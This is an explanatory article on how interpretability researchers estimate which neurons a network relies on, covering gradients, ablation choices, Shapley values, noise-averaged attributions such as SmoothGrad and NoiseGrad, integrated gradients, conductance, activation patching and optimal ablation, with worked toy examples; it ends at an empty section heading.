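# Estimating Which Neurons a Network Relies On: Noise Averaging, Adversarial Artefacts and Validation

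## What it means for a network to rely on a neuron

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple units called neurons, which can number from thousands to millions. Interpretability researchers study how trained networks work inside, and they want to know which neurons a network relies on for a given output. For example, they might ask which neurons lead a language model to write "Rome" after "The Colosseum is in", or an image classifier to label a photograph "panda". The answer has practical uses. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) traced a face-recognition model's bias against Black women to a few neurons and reduced it by switching those neurons off, without retraining the model.

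"Relies on" has several meanings, and the same neuron can count as important under one and irrelevant under another. Switching a neuron off and watching the output is therefore often not enough to tell whether a network relies on it.

### The basic terms

A neuron multiplies the numbers from the layer before it by learned weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. Its output on a particular input is called its activation. In image networks, "neuron" usually means a channel (or filter), which scans the whole picture and outputs a map of numbers. Many methods for scoring neurons began as methods for scoring input pixels, and some recent work scores parameter subcomponents, which are simple pieces of a network's weight matrices. Findings about one of these kinds of unit may not hold for the others.

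The gradient of the output with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly. If raising an activation from 2.00 to 2.01 raises the output by 0.03, the gradient is 3. Gradients take little compute because one backward pass through the network computes them for every neuron.

An attribution score is the amount of an output credited to one neuron or input feature. A common method multiplies activation by gradient. A neuron with activation 2 and gradient 3 scores 6, which is how far the output would fall if the activation dropped to zero and the output changed linearly with it. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, scored neurons by the absolute value of this product, using the log-probability of the model's most likely next word as the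 output. The field uses its terms loosely. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial on scoring input pixels, lists attribution, relevance, importance, contribution, sensitivity and saliency as synonyms, although a sensitivity and a contribution can be quite different quantities.

Ablation replaces an activation with another value to see what changes. Suppose a neuron has activation 4 on the current sentence and averages 1.5 over a large collection of text. Zero ablation replaces the 4 with 0, and mean ablation replaces it with 1.5. Noise ablation uses a random number, or the value the neuron takes when noise has corrupted the input. The remaining option, activation patching, uses the neuron's value on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of running a model on "The Colosseum is in" while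 overwriting some activations with those from "The Louvre is in". If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, the overwritten activations carried information about the landmark.

The choice of replacement changes what the experiment measures. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that zero has no special meaning for most neurons. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean ablation and values from other inputs delete only the information that varies across the inputs. A neuron with the same activation on every input would therefore look useless under mean ablation, even if the network failed without it. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), keeping only a small circuit of a language model and replacing everything else preserved the model's prediction in 33 percent of cases when the replacement was zero, 5 percent when it was the mean, and 3 percent when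 it came from another input.

A mask assigns each component a number between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of its activation to keep. With zero as the replacement value, a mask value of 0.5 turns an activation of 4 into 2. Masks let researchers ablate many components at once, fully or partially. Because mask values vary smoothly, an optimiser can use gradients to find a mask that has a desired effect.

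### Four meanings of reliance

Sensitivity is the easiest to measure. A network relies on a neuron in this sense if a small change in the neuron's activation changes the output, and the gradient measures this directly. But the gradient only describes the function close to the current activation, and a function that is flat there may be steep a short distance away.

A neuron is necessary if the output would have been different without it, which is closer to how people ordinarily talk about causes. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 methods that score input features by simulating their removal. The methods differ in how they remove a feature, which model behaviour they measure, and how they summarise the results as one number per feature. Anyone who ablates neurons has to make the same three choices.

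Another criterion is sufficiency, which applies to sets of neurons. A sufficient set reproduces the output when every other neuron is ablated, and a neuron matters if it belongs to such a set. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for sufficient sets in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta, using the task of matching a verb to its subject ("The parents" calls for "are", "The parent" for "is"). They fixed every neuron outside the set at its mean and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of it. They also ablated the chosen set to see whether the preference disappeared, since a set can be sufficient for a behaviour even when other neurons could produce it too.

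The last meaning is average contribution, and its standard measure is the Shapley value, which economists devised for dividing a joint reward fairly among the players of a cooperative game. Start with every neuron ablated and restore them one at a time in some order, noting how much the output changes as each one returns. A neuron's Shapley value is the average of its change over all possible orders. In symbols, with n neurons and V(S) for the output or accuracy when only the set S is active:

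φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out neuron i, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such sets of size |S|. Ghorbani and Zou chose this formula because it is the only one that meets these fairness conditions: a neuron that never changes performance gets zero, interchangeable neurons get equal scores, and scores on two performance measures add up to the score on their sum. The number of sets doubles with each added neuron, which makes exact calculation infeasible for a real network, so they sampled random orders of the neurons. In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 channels, ablating the 20 highest-scoring channels cut accuracy from 74 percent to 8 percent, while ablating 20 random channels left it unchanged.

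### An example where the meanings disagree

Suppose a network outputs y = min(1, h1 + h2), where h1 and h2 are the activations of two neurons and both equal 1. Their sum is 2, which the cap reduces to y = 1.

Suppose y = min(1, h1 + h2) and both neurons equal 1. Changing either neuron by 0.01 moves the sum to 1.99 or 2.01 and leaves y at 1, so both gradients are zero. Setting either neuron to zero also leaves y at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, but setting both to zero lowers y to 0. The Shapley value averages the change in y when a neuron is restored, over both possible orders. In each order, the first neuron restored raises y from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing, so each neuron has a Shapley value of 0.5.

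So a gradient method and a one-at-a-time ablation both indicate that neither neuron matters, although the two together do. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used this function, with two inputs in place of the two neurons, to show that both kinds of method fail on what they call saturation.

Two other small networks are useful comparisons, again with both activations at 1. In y = max(0, h1 + h2 − 1), the output needs both neurons. In y = 1 + h1 − h2, the two neurons cancel.

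| | min(1, h1 + h2) | max(0, h1 + h2 − 1) | 1 + h1 − h2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient for h1 and h2 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and −1 |
| Change in y without h1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Change in y without h2 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Change in y without both | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Smallest sufficient set | either neuron | both neurons | no neurons |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and −1 |

No row of the table fully describes how the network relies on its neurons. The Shapley value detects the redundant pair that the gradient misses, but it assigns 0.5 to both individually dispensable and individually indispensable neurons. That difference matters when deciding which neuron to delete.

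The cancelling pair is a problem for sufficiency. Removing both neurons leaves y at 1, so the smallest sufficient set is empty, even though removing either neuron alone changes the output by a full unit. Some researchers address this with a stricter rule. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), which scores parameter subcomponents, treats them as fully unimportant only if any selection of them can be ablated, completely or partly, without changing the output. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) adopt the same rule in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* and explain that if two components can be removed together but not separately, both are important.

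Redundancy of the min(1, h1 + h2) kind was for some time a mostly theoretical worry. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explained it with a philosophers' example in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock would have broken the bottle, so a test that removes one cause at a time finds no cause. Mueller added that nobody had yet shown a clear case of such simultaneous causes in a large language model. Backup components, which do little until something disables the component they duplicate, were already familiar. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that they make up for about 70 percent of the lost effect, so ablating the original component still shows roughly a third of its real effect.

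A network can rely on a group of neurons even when it can do without any one of them. Shilov and colleagues found six neurons, in six different layers of Llama-3.1-8B, that push the model towards words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". Removing any one does almost no damage. Removing all six changes the predicted probabilities drastically, with a median KL divergence of 4.99 (a measure of the distance between two probability distributions, zero when they are identical). The median is 0.053 when those six are kept, along with four general-purpose neurons that score among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts, and the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same layers are ablated. The joint effect can also appear suddenly. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France and zeroed three neurons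 one after another. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after the first, 0.46 after the second, and 0.000005 after the third.

Even removing a whole group of neurons may reveal little. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examines a small classifier that reads 9,216 neurons of BERT, an older language model, to tell machine-written text from human writing. Fixing each of the 53 to 92 neurons selected as most useful at its mean activation lowered the classifier's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points, because thousands of other neurons carried overlapping information. But a different test, which swapped in real activations instead of means, found that the selected neurons were partly necessary.

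### The trouble with searching for large effects

Testing combinations of neurons can reveal the many effects that single ablations miss. A layer of only 100 neurons has more than 10³⁰ combinations, too many to test one by one, so researchers search efficiently by following gradients towards whatever changes the output most. This creates a new problem, which researchers first noticed in work on input images.

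An adversarial example is an input with a slight change, usually found by following gradients, that makes the network's output change greatly. For example, a classifier may mislabel an altered photograph of a panda that still looks like a panda to any person. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave a simple explanation of why such small changes can have large effects. If a unit adds up 100,000 inputs, each with a weight of plus or minus 0.01, shifting every input by 0.007 in the direction that raises the sum increases it by 0.007 × 0.01 × 100,000 = 7. A single gradient step finds this combination of shifts, but random noise almost never does. When each input shifts by the same amount in a random direction, the shifts mostly cancel, and the sum typically changes by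 about 0.02.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026) proved in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* that a single gradient step has at least a 95 percent chance of flipping the classification made by an image network with random, untrained weights, under some conditions on the network's shape. A large effect on the output is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a search has found something the network learned to do.

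The same arithmetic applies to hidden neurons as to pixels, because they also feed into weighted sums. An optimiser that adjusts thousands of activations or mask values can make thousands of small effects add up in a way they never do on ordinary inputs. A gradient-based search for influential neurons or damaging perturbations may therefore find oddities of the network instead of its normal computation. Researchers call such a result an artefact. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, encountered artefacts when they learned masks over image pixels. Cautious tests, such as removing one neuron at a time, overlook redundant neurons, but the powerful searches that would find them can also make neurons look important when they are not.

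Researchers have responded in four main ways. Some average gradients or predictions over random noise to reduce the effect of irregularities at any one point. Some intervene on neurons directly and trust only the change they observe. Others learn the smallest set of neurons that suffices for the output. A more recent group accepts an answer only if it holds under ablations that an optimiser has chosen to break it. These groups disagree about whether the effects of adversarial examples are artefacts or a real part of what the network computes, and about whether random or worst-case ablation describes that computation more accurately. They have no agreed way to settle these questions or to test a measure of importance because, as Nielsen and colleagues observe of pixel attributions, nobody has the correct explanation to compare a score against.

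## The case for averaging gradients and predictions over random noise

Researchers who average over random noise think gradients are misleading mainly because they measure change at too small a scale. As a network's inputs or activations change, its output follows a broad trend with many small, fast fluctuations on top. These fluctuations barely change the output, but they can dominate the gradient at any single point. Averaging over many nearby points should cancel the fluctuations and leave the trend.

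Most of the evidence that networks behave this way concerns input pixels. In *SmoothGrad* (2017), Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues gradually changed a photograph's pixels by a tiny random amount and plotted the gradient for one pixel along the way. The first and last images looked identical to a person, and the classifier labelled every image between them correctly, yet the gradient changed sharply. Part of the cause is network design. Many networks use ReLU, a function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the gradient jumps whenever a neuron switches on or off. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traces much of the rapid variation between neighbouring pixels to max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values.

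### A ripple on a trend

Suppose a network's output is f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), where x is a neuron's activation. The sine term never changes the output by more than 0.01, but it makes the gradient, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), vary between −9 and 11. When the activation is close to 2, setting the neuron to zero lowers the output by about 2, but multiplying activation by gradient can give any score from about −18 to 22.

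The smoothed function replaces each output with an average over noise:

f_s(x) = E[f(x + e)]

Here e is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s, and E means the average over all such draws. If x is a list of activations or pixels, each gets an independent draw. In the example, smoothing leaves the trend unchanged and multiplies the ripple by exp(−(1000s)²/2). With s = 0.001, the gradient still ranges from about −5.1 to 7.1. With s = 0.01, which is wider than one cycle of the ripple, the gradient is 1 to many decimal places.

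The gradient of the smoothed function has two equivalent forms:

∇f_s(x) = E[∇f(x + e)] = E[e f(x + e)] / s²

The first form holds because averaging and differentiating can be done in either order, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients. The second comes from writing f_s(x) as an integral of f(u) times a Gaussian density centred on x. Only the density depends on x, and differentiating it multiplies it by (u − x)/s², which is e/s². Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, use both forms and identify the second as Stein's lemma. The second form needs only the network's outputs, so it works even where the output jumps and has no gradient.

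In practice, researchers average a limited number of draws, so the result can be noisy. With s = 0.01, single gradients in the ripple example have a standard deviation of about 7, so an average of 50 has a standard error of about 1, which is as large as the trend. The form that uses only outputs is noisier, and its single draws have a standard deviation of about 200 for x near 2. Subtracting f(x) from each output first removes most of that noise without changing the expected value.

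### Why averaged predictions are hard to exploit

Smoothing also limits how far a small change can move a prediction. Suppose f lies between 0 and 1, as a probability does, and consider a direction v of length 1. By the second form of the gradient, the slope of f_s in that direction is E[(v·e) f(x + e)] / s², where v·e is the part of the noise that lies along v. This is largest if f equals 1 whenever v·e is positive and 0 whenever it is negative. Since v·e is itself Gaussian with standard deviation s, its positive part averages s/√(2π), and dividing by s² gives the bound:

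slope of f_s ≤ 1 / (s√(2π))

The slope is at most 0.8 when s = 0.5, so a step of length 0.1 moves the averaged prediction by at most 0.08. This bound does not depend on the number of neurons or pixels. *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses Stein's lemma to derive a bound that tightens as the averaged prediction approaches 0 or 1. For the same s, the slope is at most about 0.05 when the averaged prediction is 0.99.

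Liu, Cheng and colleagues introduced an early method of this kind, Random Self-Ensemble, in 2017 as a defence against adversarial examples. They inserted layers that add random noise inside an image classifier, kept the noise on during training and use, and averaged the predictions from several runs. Because the noise enters hidden layers as well as the input, the method smooths the network's response to its own activations. Researchers who learn masks sometimes randomly jitter them for a similar reason.

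The protection applies only to input changes that are short compared with s. The earlier adversarial shift of 0.007 in each of 100,000 inputs has length 0.007 × √100,000, or about 2.2. With s = 0.5, the bound on the change in the prediction is 1.8, which is uninformative because the prediction cannot change by more than 1.

An attack can also target the average prediction directly. Salman and colleagues averaged a classifier's probabilities for the correct label over several noisy copies of an image, then followed the gradient of the logarithm of that average to lower it. They repeated this step many times, keeping the total change to the image within a set length. Averaging before taking the logarithm mattered, because earlier researchers had averaged the losses of the noisy copies instead and their attack did not work well. Training on the new adversarial examples raised the accuracy that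 the team could prove on ImageNet photographs from 49 to 56 percent, for any change of length up to about 0.5.

So a search for important neurons that uses averaged predictions cannot exploit very small changes, but it can still find larger damaging ones. The bound applies only to the exact average. If the search reuses the same 50 noise draws at every step, as an attack can, some small-scale variation in the predictions remains for it to exploit.

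### SmoothGrad and its variants

SmoothGrad estimates the smoothed gradient of an image classifier by adding Gaussian noise to the picture n times and averaging the n gradients:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + e_k)

Smilkov and colleagues recommended noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 20 percent of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 samples. In a random sample of 200 images, they judged the resulting maps consistently more coherent than raw gradients, with the highlighted pixels more often on the object. They had no correct map to compare against, and acknowledged that the improvement might have another cause, such as noise affecting different textures differently.

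Small changes to SmoothGrad's formula alter what it measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for scoring input features, notes that SmoothGrad is the exact gradient of the smoothed model only if the gradients keep their signs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes two further variants: SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

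| Method | Quantity computed over the noise | Score for f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x), with s = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | Average gradient | 1 |
| SmoothGrad with absolute values | Average size of the gradient | 6.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | Average squared gradient | 51 |
| VarGrad | Variance of the gradient | 50 |

The average of the squares always equals the square of the average plus the variance, here 1 + 50. SmoothGrad-Squared therefore keeps the fluctuations that SmoothGrad cancels, and VarGrad measures only those fluctuations. If f(x) = 3x, the gradient is 3 everywhere, so VarGrad gives x a score of zero even though the network depends on it. *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) shows that, for smooth functions in general, VarGrad depends on how the gradient changes and not on the gradient itself. In tests that retrain the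 network after removing high-scoring pixels, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than plain SmoothGrad. Averaging the fluctuations away cannot explain this result, because both methods keep them.

NoiseGrad, from Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, puts the noise on the network's weights and leaves the input alone:

NoiseGrad(x) = (1/m) Σ ∇f(x; W × η_k)

Bykov and colleagues multiply each weight in W by its own random number η, drawn from a Gaussian with mean 1. They increase the noise level until the network loses about 5 percent of its accuracy above chance. They had noticed that the usual SmoothGrad noise is strong enough to push images over the boundary between two classes, which lowers accuracy considerably. They suspected that SmoothGrad works partly because it picks up strong gradients near that boundary, and that shifting the weights moves the boundary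 towards the image instead.

One test used handwritten digits pasted over unrelated photographs, so the evidence for the label should lie on the digit. The share of top-scoring pixels that fell in the right place rose from 0.73 for raw gradients to 0.83 for both SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad. NoiseGrad's maps were much steadier under small changes to the input, with a sensitivity of 0.022 against 0.059 for SmoothGrad and 0.076 for raw gradients. Scores on a measure of faithfulness differed little, at 0.341 for raw gradients, 0.347 for SmoothGrad and 0.364 for NoiseGrad, each with a standard deviation of about 0.15.

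### Averaging along a path

Integrated gradients takes its average along a straight line instead of over a cloud of noise. The line runs from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from the baseline to x. The integral is the average gradient for feature i along this path, and the factor in front is how far that feature moved. The scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the ripple example with a baseline of zero, the score is exactly x + 0.01 sin(1000x), so for x near 2 it lies between 1.99 and 2.01.

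Averaging gradients along a path also helps with redundant neurons, whose contribution may not show up when averaging over local noise. In the earlier network y = min(1, h1 + h2), with both activations at 1, noise with s = 0.1 almost never brings the sum below the cap, so the averaged gradients are practically zero, like the raw ones. Even with s = 1, they reach only 0.24. On a straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the sum is below the cap for the first half, so integrated gradients gives each neuron 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

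The price is a dependence on the baseline. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, point out that with a black baseline, black pixels always score zero, even if the object in the picture is black. Their alternative, SmoothTaylor, replaces the fixed baseline with random points z near the input:

SmoothTaylor_i(x) = (1/R) Σ (x_i − z_i) × ∂f(z)/∂x_i

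When z is the input plus Gaussian noise, this is a form of SmoothGrad in which the noise multiplies each gradient. It avoids the black-pixel problem, but if f is linear, positive and negative noise cancel and every feature's score averages to zero.

### Scores for hidden neurons

All of these formulas apply to hidden neurons if x stands for a layer's activations and f for the rest of the network. Two methods from 2018 instead vary the input and recompute the activations, so they only use combinations of activations that some input produces.

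The simpler is internal influence, from Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. It averages a neuron's gradient over a chosen distribution P of inputs:

Influence(h) = E[∂f/∂h], with x drawn from P

If P is a single image, this is the ordinary gradient. If P is one image plus Gaussian noise, it is SmoothGrad for a hidden neuron. Leino and colleagues mostly used all the images of one class. In a 4,096-neuron layer of VGG16, an image classifier, they kept the neurons with the strongest positive and negative influence and set the others to zero. With as few as 1 percent of the neurons, the network could recognise a class as well as it did with all of them. With the best number of neurons, the share of chainsaw pictures recognised rose from 14 to 71 percent, compared with 21 percent when they chose neurons by average activation.

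Internal influence ignores how active a neuron is. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed conductance, which measures how much of the integrated-gradients score passes through a neuron h:

Cond(h) = Σ_i (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂h)(∂h/∂x_i) dα

Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, used the chain rule to reduce this to ∫ (∂f/∂h)(dh/dα) dα, which a simple sum approximates:

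Cond(h) ≈ Σ_k (∂f/∂h at x_k) × [h(x_k) − h(x_{k−1})]

A neuron's conductance is the sum, over the steps along the path, of its gradient times the change in its activation. The conductances of all the neurons in a layer add up to f(x) − f(x′). *Which Neurons Matter in IR?* (2024) applies conductance to a language model that ranks documents by how well they match a search query.

The two measures can differ even in sign. Suppose h = −x and f = h, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, so the output falls from 0 to −1. Internal influence is +1 and conductance is −1. Dhamdhere and colleagues regard the +1 as an error. It has the wrong sign for the neuron's contribution, but it correctly describes sensitivity, since raising h raises the output.

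Neither conductance nor internal influence clearly beats a single gradient at predicting ablations. Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off channels of an Inception image classifier one at a time, on 100 images, and compared the drop in the output with each score. The correlation was 0.79 for conductance, 0.49 for internal influence and 0.92 for plain gradient times activation. They argue that removing one channel at a time resembles taking a gradient and so favours the gradient method. Conductance did better at picking channels for a new classifier, which reached 69 percent accuracy with five channels chosen by conductance and 57 percent with five chosen by gradient times activation.

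Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje ablated a tenth of a layer's neurons together in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. In the first layer, the average error in predicting the change in output was 457.9 for conductance and 457.3 for a single gradient multiplied by the change in activation. In the second layer, the errors were 255.5 and 255.3. Conductance took about 40 times as long to compute. The researchers warn that the two methods may not be equally accurate on other networks, because a single gradient fails when the output is saturated.

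### Choosing the amount of noise

The noise level can decide which neuron ranks first. Let f = 0.01 sin(1000a) + b, with neuron a at 0. Without noise, a has a gradient of 10 and b a gradient of 1. With s = 0.003, the average gradient for a falls to 0.11, so b ranks first. In *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) describe this in terms of frequency. Taking a gradient amplifies fast variation and adding noise suppresses it, so the combination favours a band of frequencies that depends on s. They show maps of the same photograph that highlight different pixels at different noise levels, and warn against picking the level whose map looks most plausible.

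Too much noise produces inputs and activations unlike those in training. *AdaptGrad* (2024) shows that SmoothGrad's noise can push pixels outside their valid range, and puts the share of such invalid noise as high as 12.62 percent. The same can happen to hidden neurons. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, but Gaussian noise makes an inactive one negative half the time. Small noise on each neuron also adds up. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, noise with s = 0.5 moves the activation vector a distance of about 32.

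Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, proved an upper limit on how much SmoothGrad's maps can depend on any one training example. This limit shrinks with more noise, but their limit on the distance between the smoothed map and the original gradient grows in proportion to s. When they trained networks on two separate parts of ImageNet, the smoothed maps for the same picture agreed better than the raw ones, but could look quite unlike the raw gradient. They recommend more smoothing for discovering patterns in data and less for finding out why a particular network made a mistake. Asking which neurons a given network relies on is closer to the second task.

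Recent work has made attributions much more stable without making them much more faithful. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, follow the same path as integrated gradients but divide each change in the output among the pixels by weights:

w_i = exp(g_i²/τ) / Σ_j exp(g_j²/τ)

Here g_i is the gradient for pixel i, and a larger τ spreads the credit more evenly. In ResNet101, an image classifier, the largest change in the map under small random perturbations was 0.69 for integrated gradients, 0.14 for SmoothGrad and 0.00009 for the new method. Much of that gap arises because the new method's weights sum to 1 over all the pixels, so each score is tiny. A measure that adjusts for the size of the scores gave 30, 102 and 1.1. Across six networks, the new method improved on the next-best method by a factor of 1.4 to 13 on this adjusted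 measure.

Its average lead was only 0.44 percent on tests that reveal or remove pixels in order of importance. SmoothGrad did worse than integrated gradients on all three tests in all six networks. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a very large τ gives every pixel the same score whatever the network computes.

The fluctuations may also be part of how a network works. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue that a smoothed gradient explains a substitute for the network, and they measure the gap between the two. They also trained otherwise identical image classifiers with smoother versions of ReLU, and found that smoother functions gave less grainy gradients, even without averaging. They conclude that grainy gradients reflect sharp transitions that the network has learned and sometimes uses to make its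 predictions.

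## The case for intervening on neurons directly

A network relies on a neuron if the neuron affects its output. Many researchers therefore treat importance as a causal claim and test it by changing the neuron and observing the output. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, object that gradients describe a network only near its current activations, even when combined over many inputs. They name internal influence and conductance as examples, although the objection fits conductance less well because conductance follows activations along a whole path. An intervention measures the full change in the output, but the result depends on which value replaces the neuron's activation, and testing every neuron in a large model can take weeks.

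### Activation patching step by step

Activation patching needs two inputs that differ in the information of interest. Many studies of language models use an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and Mary gives an apple to someone. GPT-2 small, an early model from OpenAI, completes it with "John". In the second sentence, other names replace Mary and John. The researcher then takes these steps:

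1. Run the model on the original (clean) sentence and store every activation.
2. Run it on the altered (corrupted) sentence and record a score for the output, such as how strongly the model prefers "John" to "Mary".
3. Run it on the corrupted sentence again, but overwrite one neuron with its stored clean activation and let the later layers recompute.
4. Subtract the score in step 2 from the score in step 3.

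Suppose the score is 4 on the clean sentence, 0 on the corrupted one and 1 after patching. Patching the neuron has then restored a quarter of the model's preference for "John".

A matching second sentence can be hard to find. In a 2022 study of how language models recall facts, Meng and colleagues instead corrupted the input with Gaussian noise. A language model first turns each word into a list of numbers, and they added noise to the numbers for the subject of the sentence until the model lost the right answer. They then restored one component at a time to its clean value and measured how much of the answer's probability came back. They mainly restored the model's whole internal state at one word and layer, rather than single neurons. The noise has to be strong enough to destroy information, unlike the noise in SmoothGrad, which should be weak enough to leave the prediction unchanged. The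 corrupted input may therefore be unlike anything the model met in training.

Researchers can also patch in the opposite direction, by putting corrupted activations into the clean run. Restoring a neuron tests whether it is enough to recover the answer, and corrupting it tests whether the answer depends on it. In the earlier network y = min(1, h1 + h2), with clean activations of 1 and corrupted activations of 0, restoring either neuron raises y from 0 to 1, but corrupting either one leaves y at 1. In y = max(0, h1 + h2 − 1), with the same activations, restoring either neuron leaves y at 0, but corrupting either one lowers y from 1 to 0.

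In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta. They compared the base model with a version trained to follow instructions, using a task that requires an answer in capital letters. Attention heads are the components that move information between words. Ablating a few top-ranked heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little of it.

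### What the replacement value assumes

Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which replacing a neuron's value can damage the output. Deletion removes information that the neuron carried about the current input. Spoofing inserts false information, either because the new value suits a different input or because it conflicts with the other activations in a way that never occurred in training. Only the damage from deletion reflects what the neuron contributed, but an ablation experiment measures the combined damage. Each choice of replacement value limits spoofing only under a particular assumption.

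| Replacement | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Zero | Later layers treat zero as "no information" |
| Mean activation | The average is a neutral value |
| Value from a random other input | Later layers can cope with a value that fits another input |
| Value from a matched input | The two inputs differ only in the information of interest |
| Current activation plus Gaussian noise | The noise is strong enough to hide the information |

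Matched inputs and added noise may also preserve some of the information that the researcher meant to delete, because the new value still depends partly on the current input.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the rest, and the later layers square it, so the output is always 1. Zero ablation and mean ablation both set the activation to 0, so the output falls to 0. The neuron looks essential, although the output is the same whether its activation is 1 or −1.

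Li and Janson's solution, optimal ablation, uses the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x, a), M(x))]

Here M(x) is the model's normal output on input x, M(x, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, L measures the difference between them, and E averages over inputs. In the squaring example, a* is 1 or −1 and the damage is zero. No replacement that ignores the current input can do less damage on average than a*, because a random replacement gives an average of the losses for individual constants, and that average cannot be lower than the smallest of them. There is no formula for a*, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

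They compared the methods on GPT-2 small with the Mary and John sentences, scoring attention heads and whole blocks of neurons. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33 percent as much damage as mean ablation, 18 percent as much as substituting values from random other inputs, and 11 percent as much as zero ablation. All four methods delete all the component's information about the current input, so the extra damage under the other three must be spoofing. Most of the apparent importance in the older measurements therefore came from the replacement value. The methods also ranked the components differently. The correlation with the ranking from matched inputs was 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for mean ablation and 0.59 for zero ablation.

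Like mean ablation, optimal ablation gives a zero score to any neuron whose activation never varies. It also misses redundant neurons when applied to one component at a time.

### Neuron Shapley

Neuron Shapley deals with redundancy by averaging a channel's effect over many sets of ablated channels. Ghorbani and Zou ablate a channel by fixing it at its mean output over a set of validation images, so that later layers still receive a typical signal, although they call this "zeroing out". To estimate the Shapley values, they ablate the channels one after another in many random orders.

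Two shortcuts make the calculation feasible. Once accuracy has dropped below a threshold in one of these orders, the algorithm gives the remaining channels no credit and does not test them. It also keeps a confidence interval for each channel and stops sampling those that clearly belong inside or outside the top 100. In SqueezeNet, a network with 2,976 channels, this adaptive sampling cut the number of samples for most channels from about 100,000 to under 10,000. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.988 with the ranking from the slower calculation.

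In several image-recognition tasks, Ghorbani and Zou found that fewer than 30 channels were crucial for accuracy. Ablating the top 30 channels in Inception-v3 reduced its accuracy to chance, while choosing channels by conductance required ablating about twice as many. They also scored channels for single classes. After they ablated the ten most important for "carousel", the network recognised 20 percent of carousels, compared with 64 percent when the ten were chosen by conductance. In the biased face model, which infers gender from photographs, ablating the channels with the most negative values raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7 to 81.9 percent. The method can also identify channels that adversarial attacks exploit.

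These experiments show that a few particular channels are necessary for Inception-v3 to work, but not that they are sufficient. Spoofing may also account for some of the collapse, since many of the top channels are in early layers, where freezing a channel at its mean changes the input to every later layer.

### The gradient shortcut

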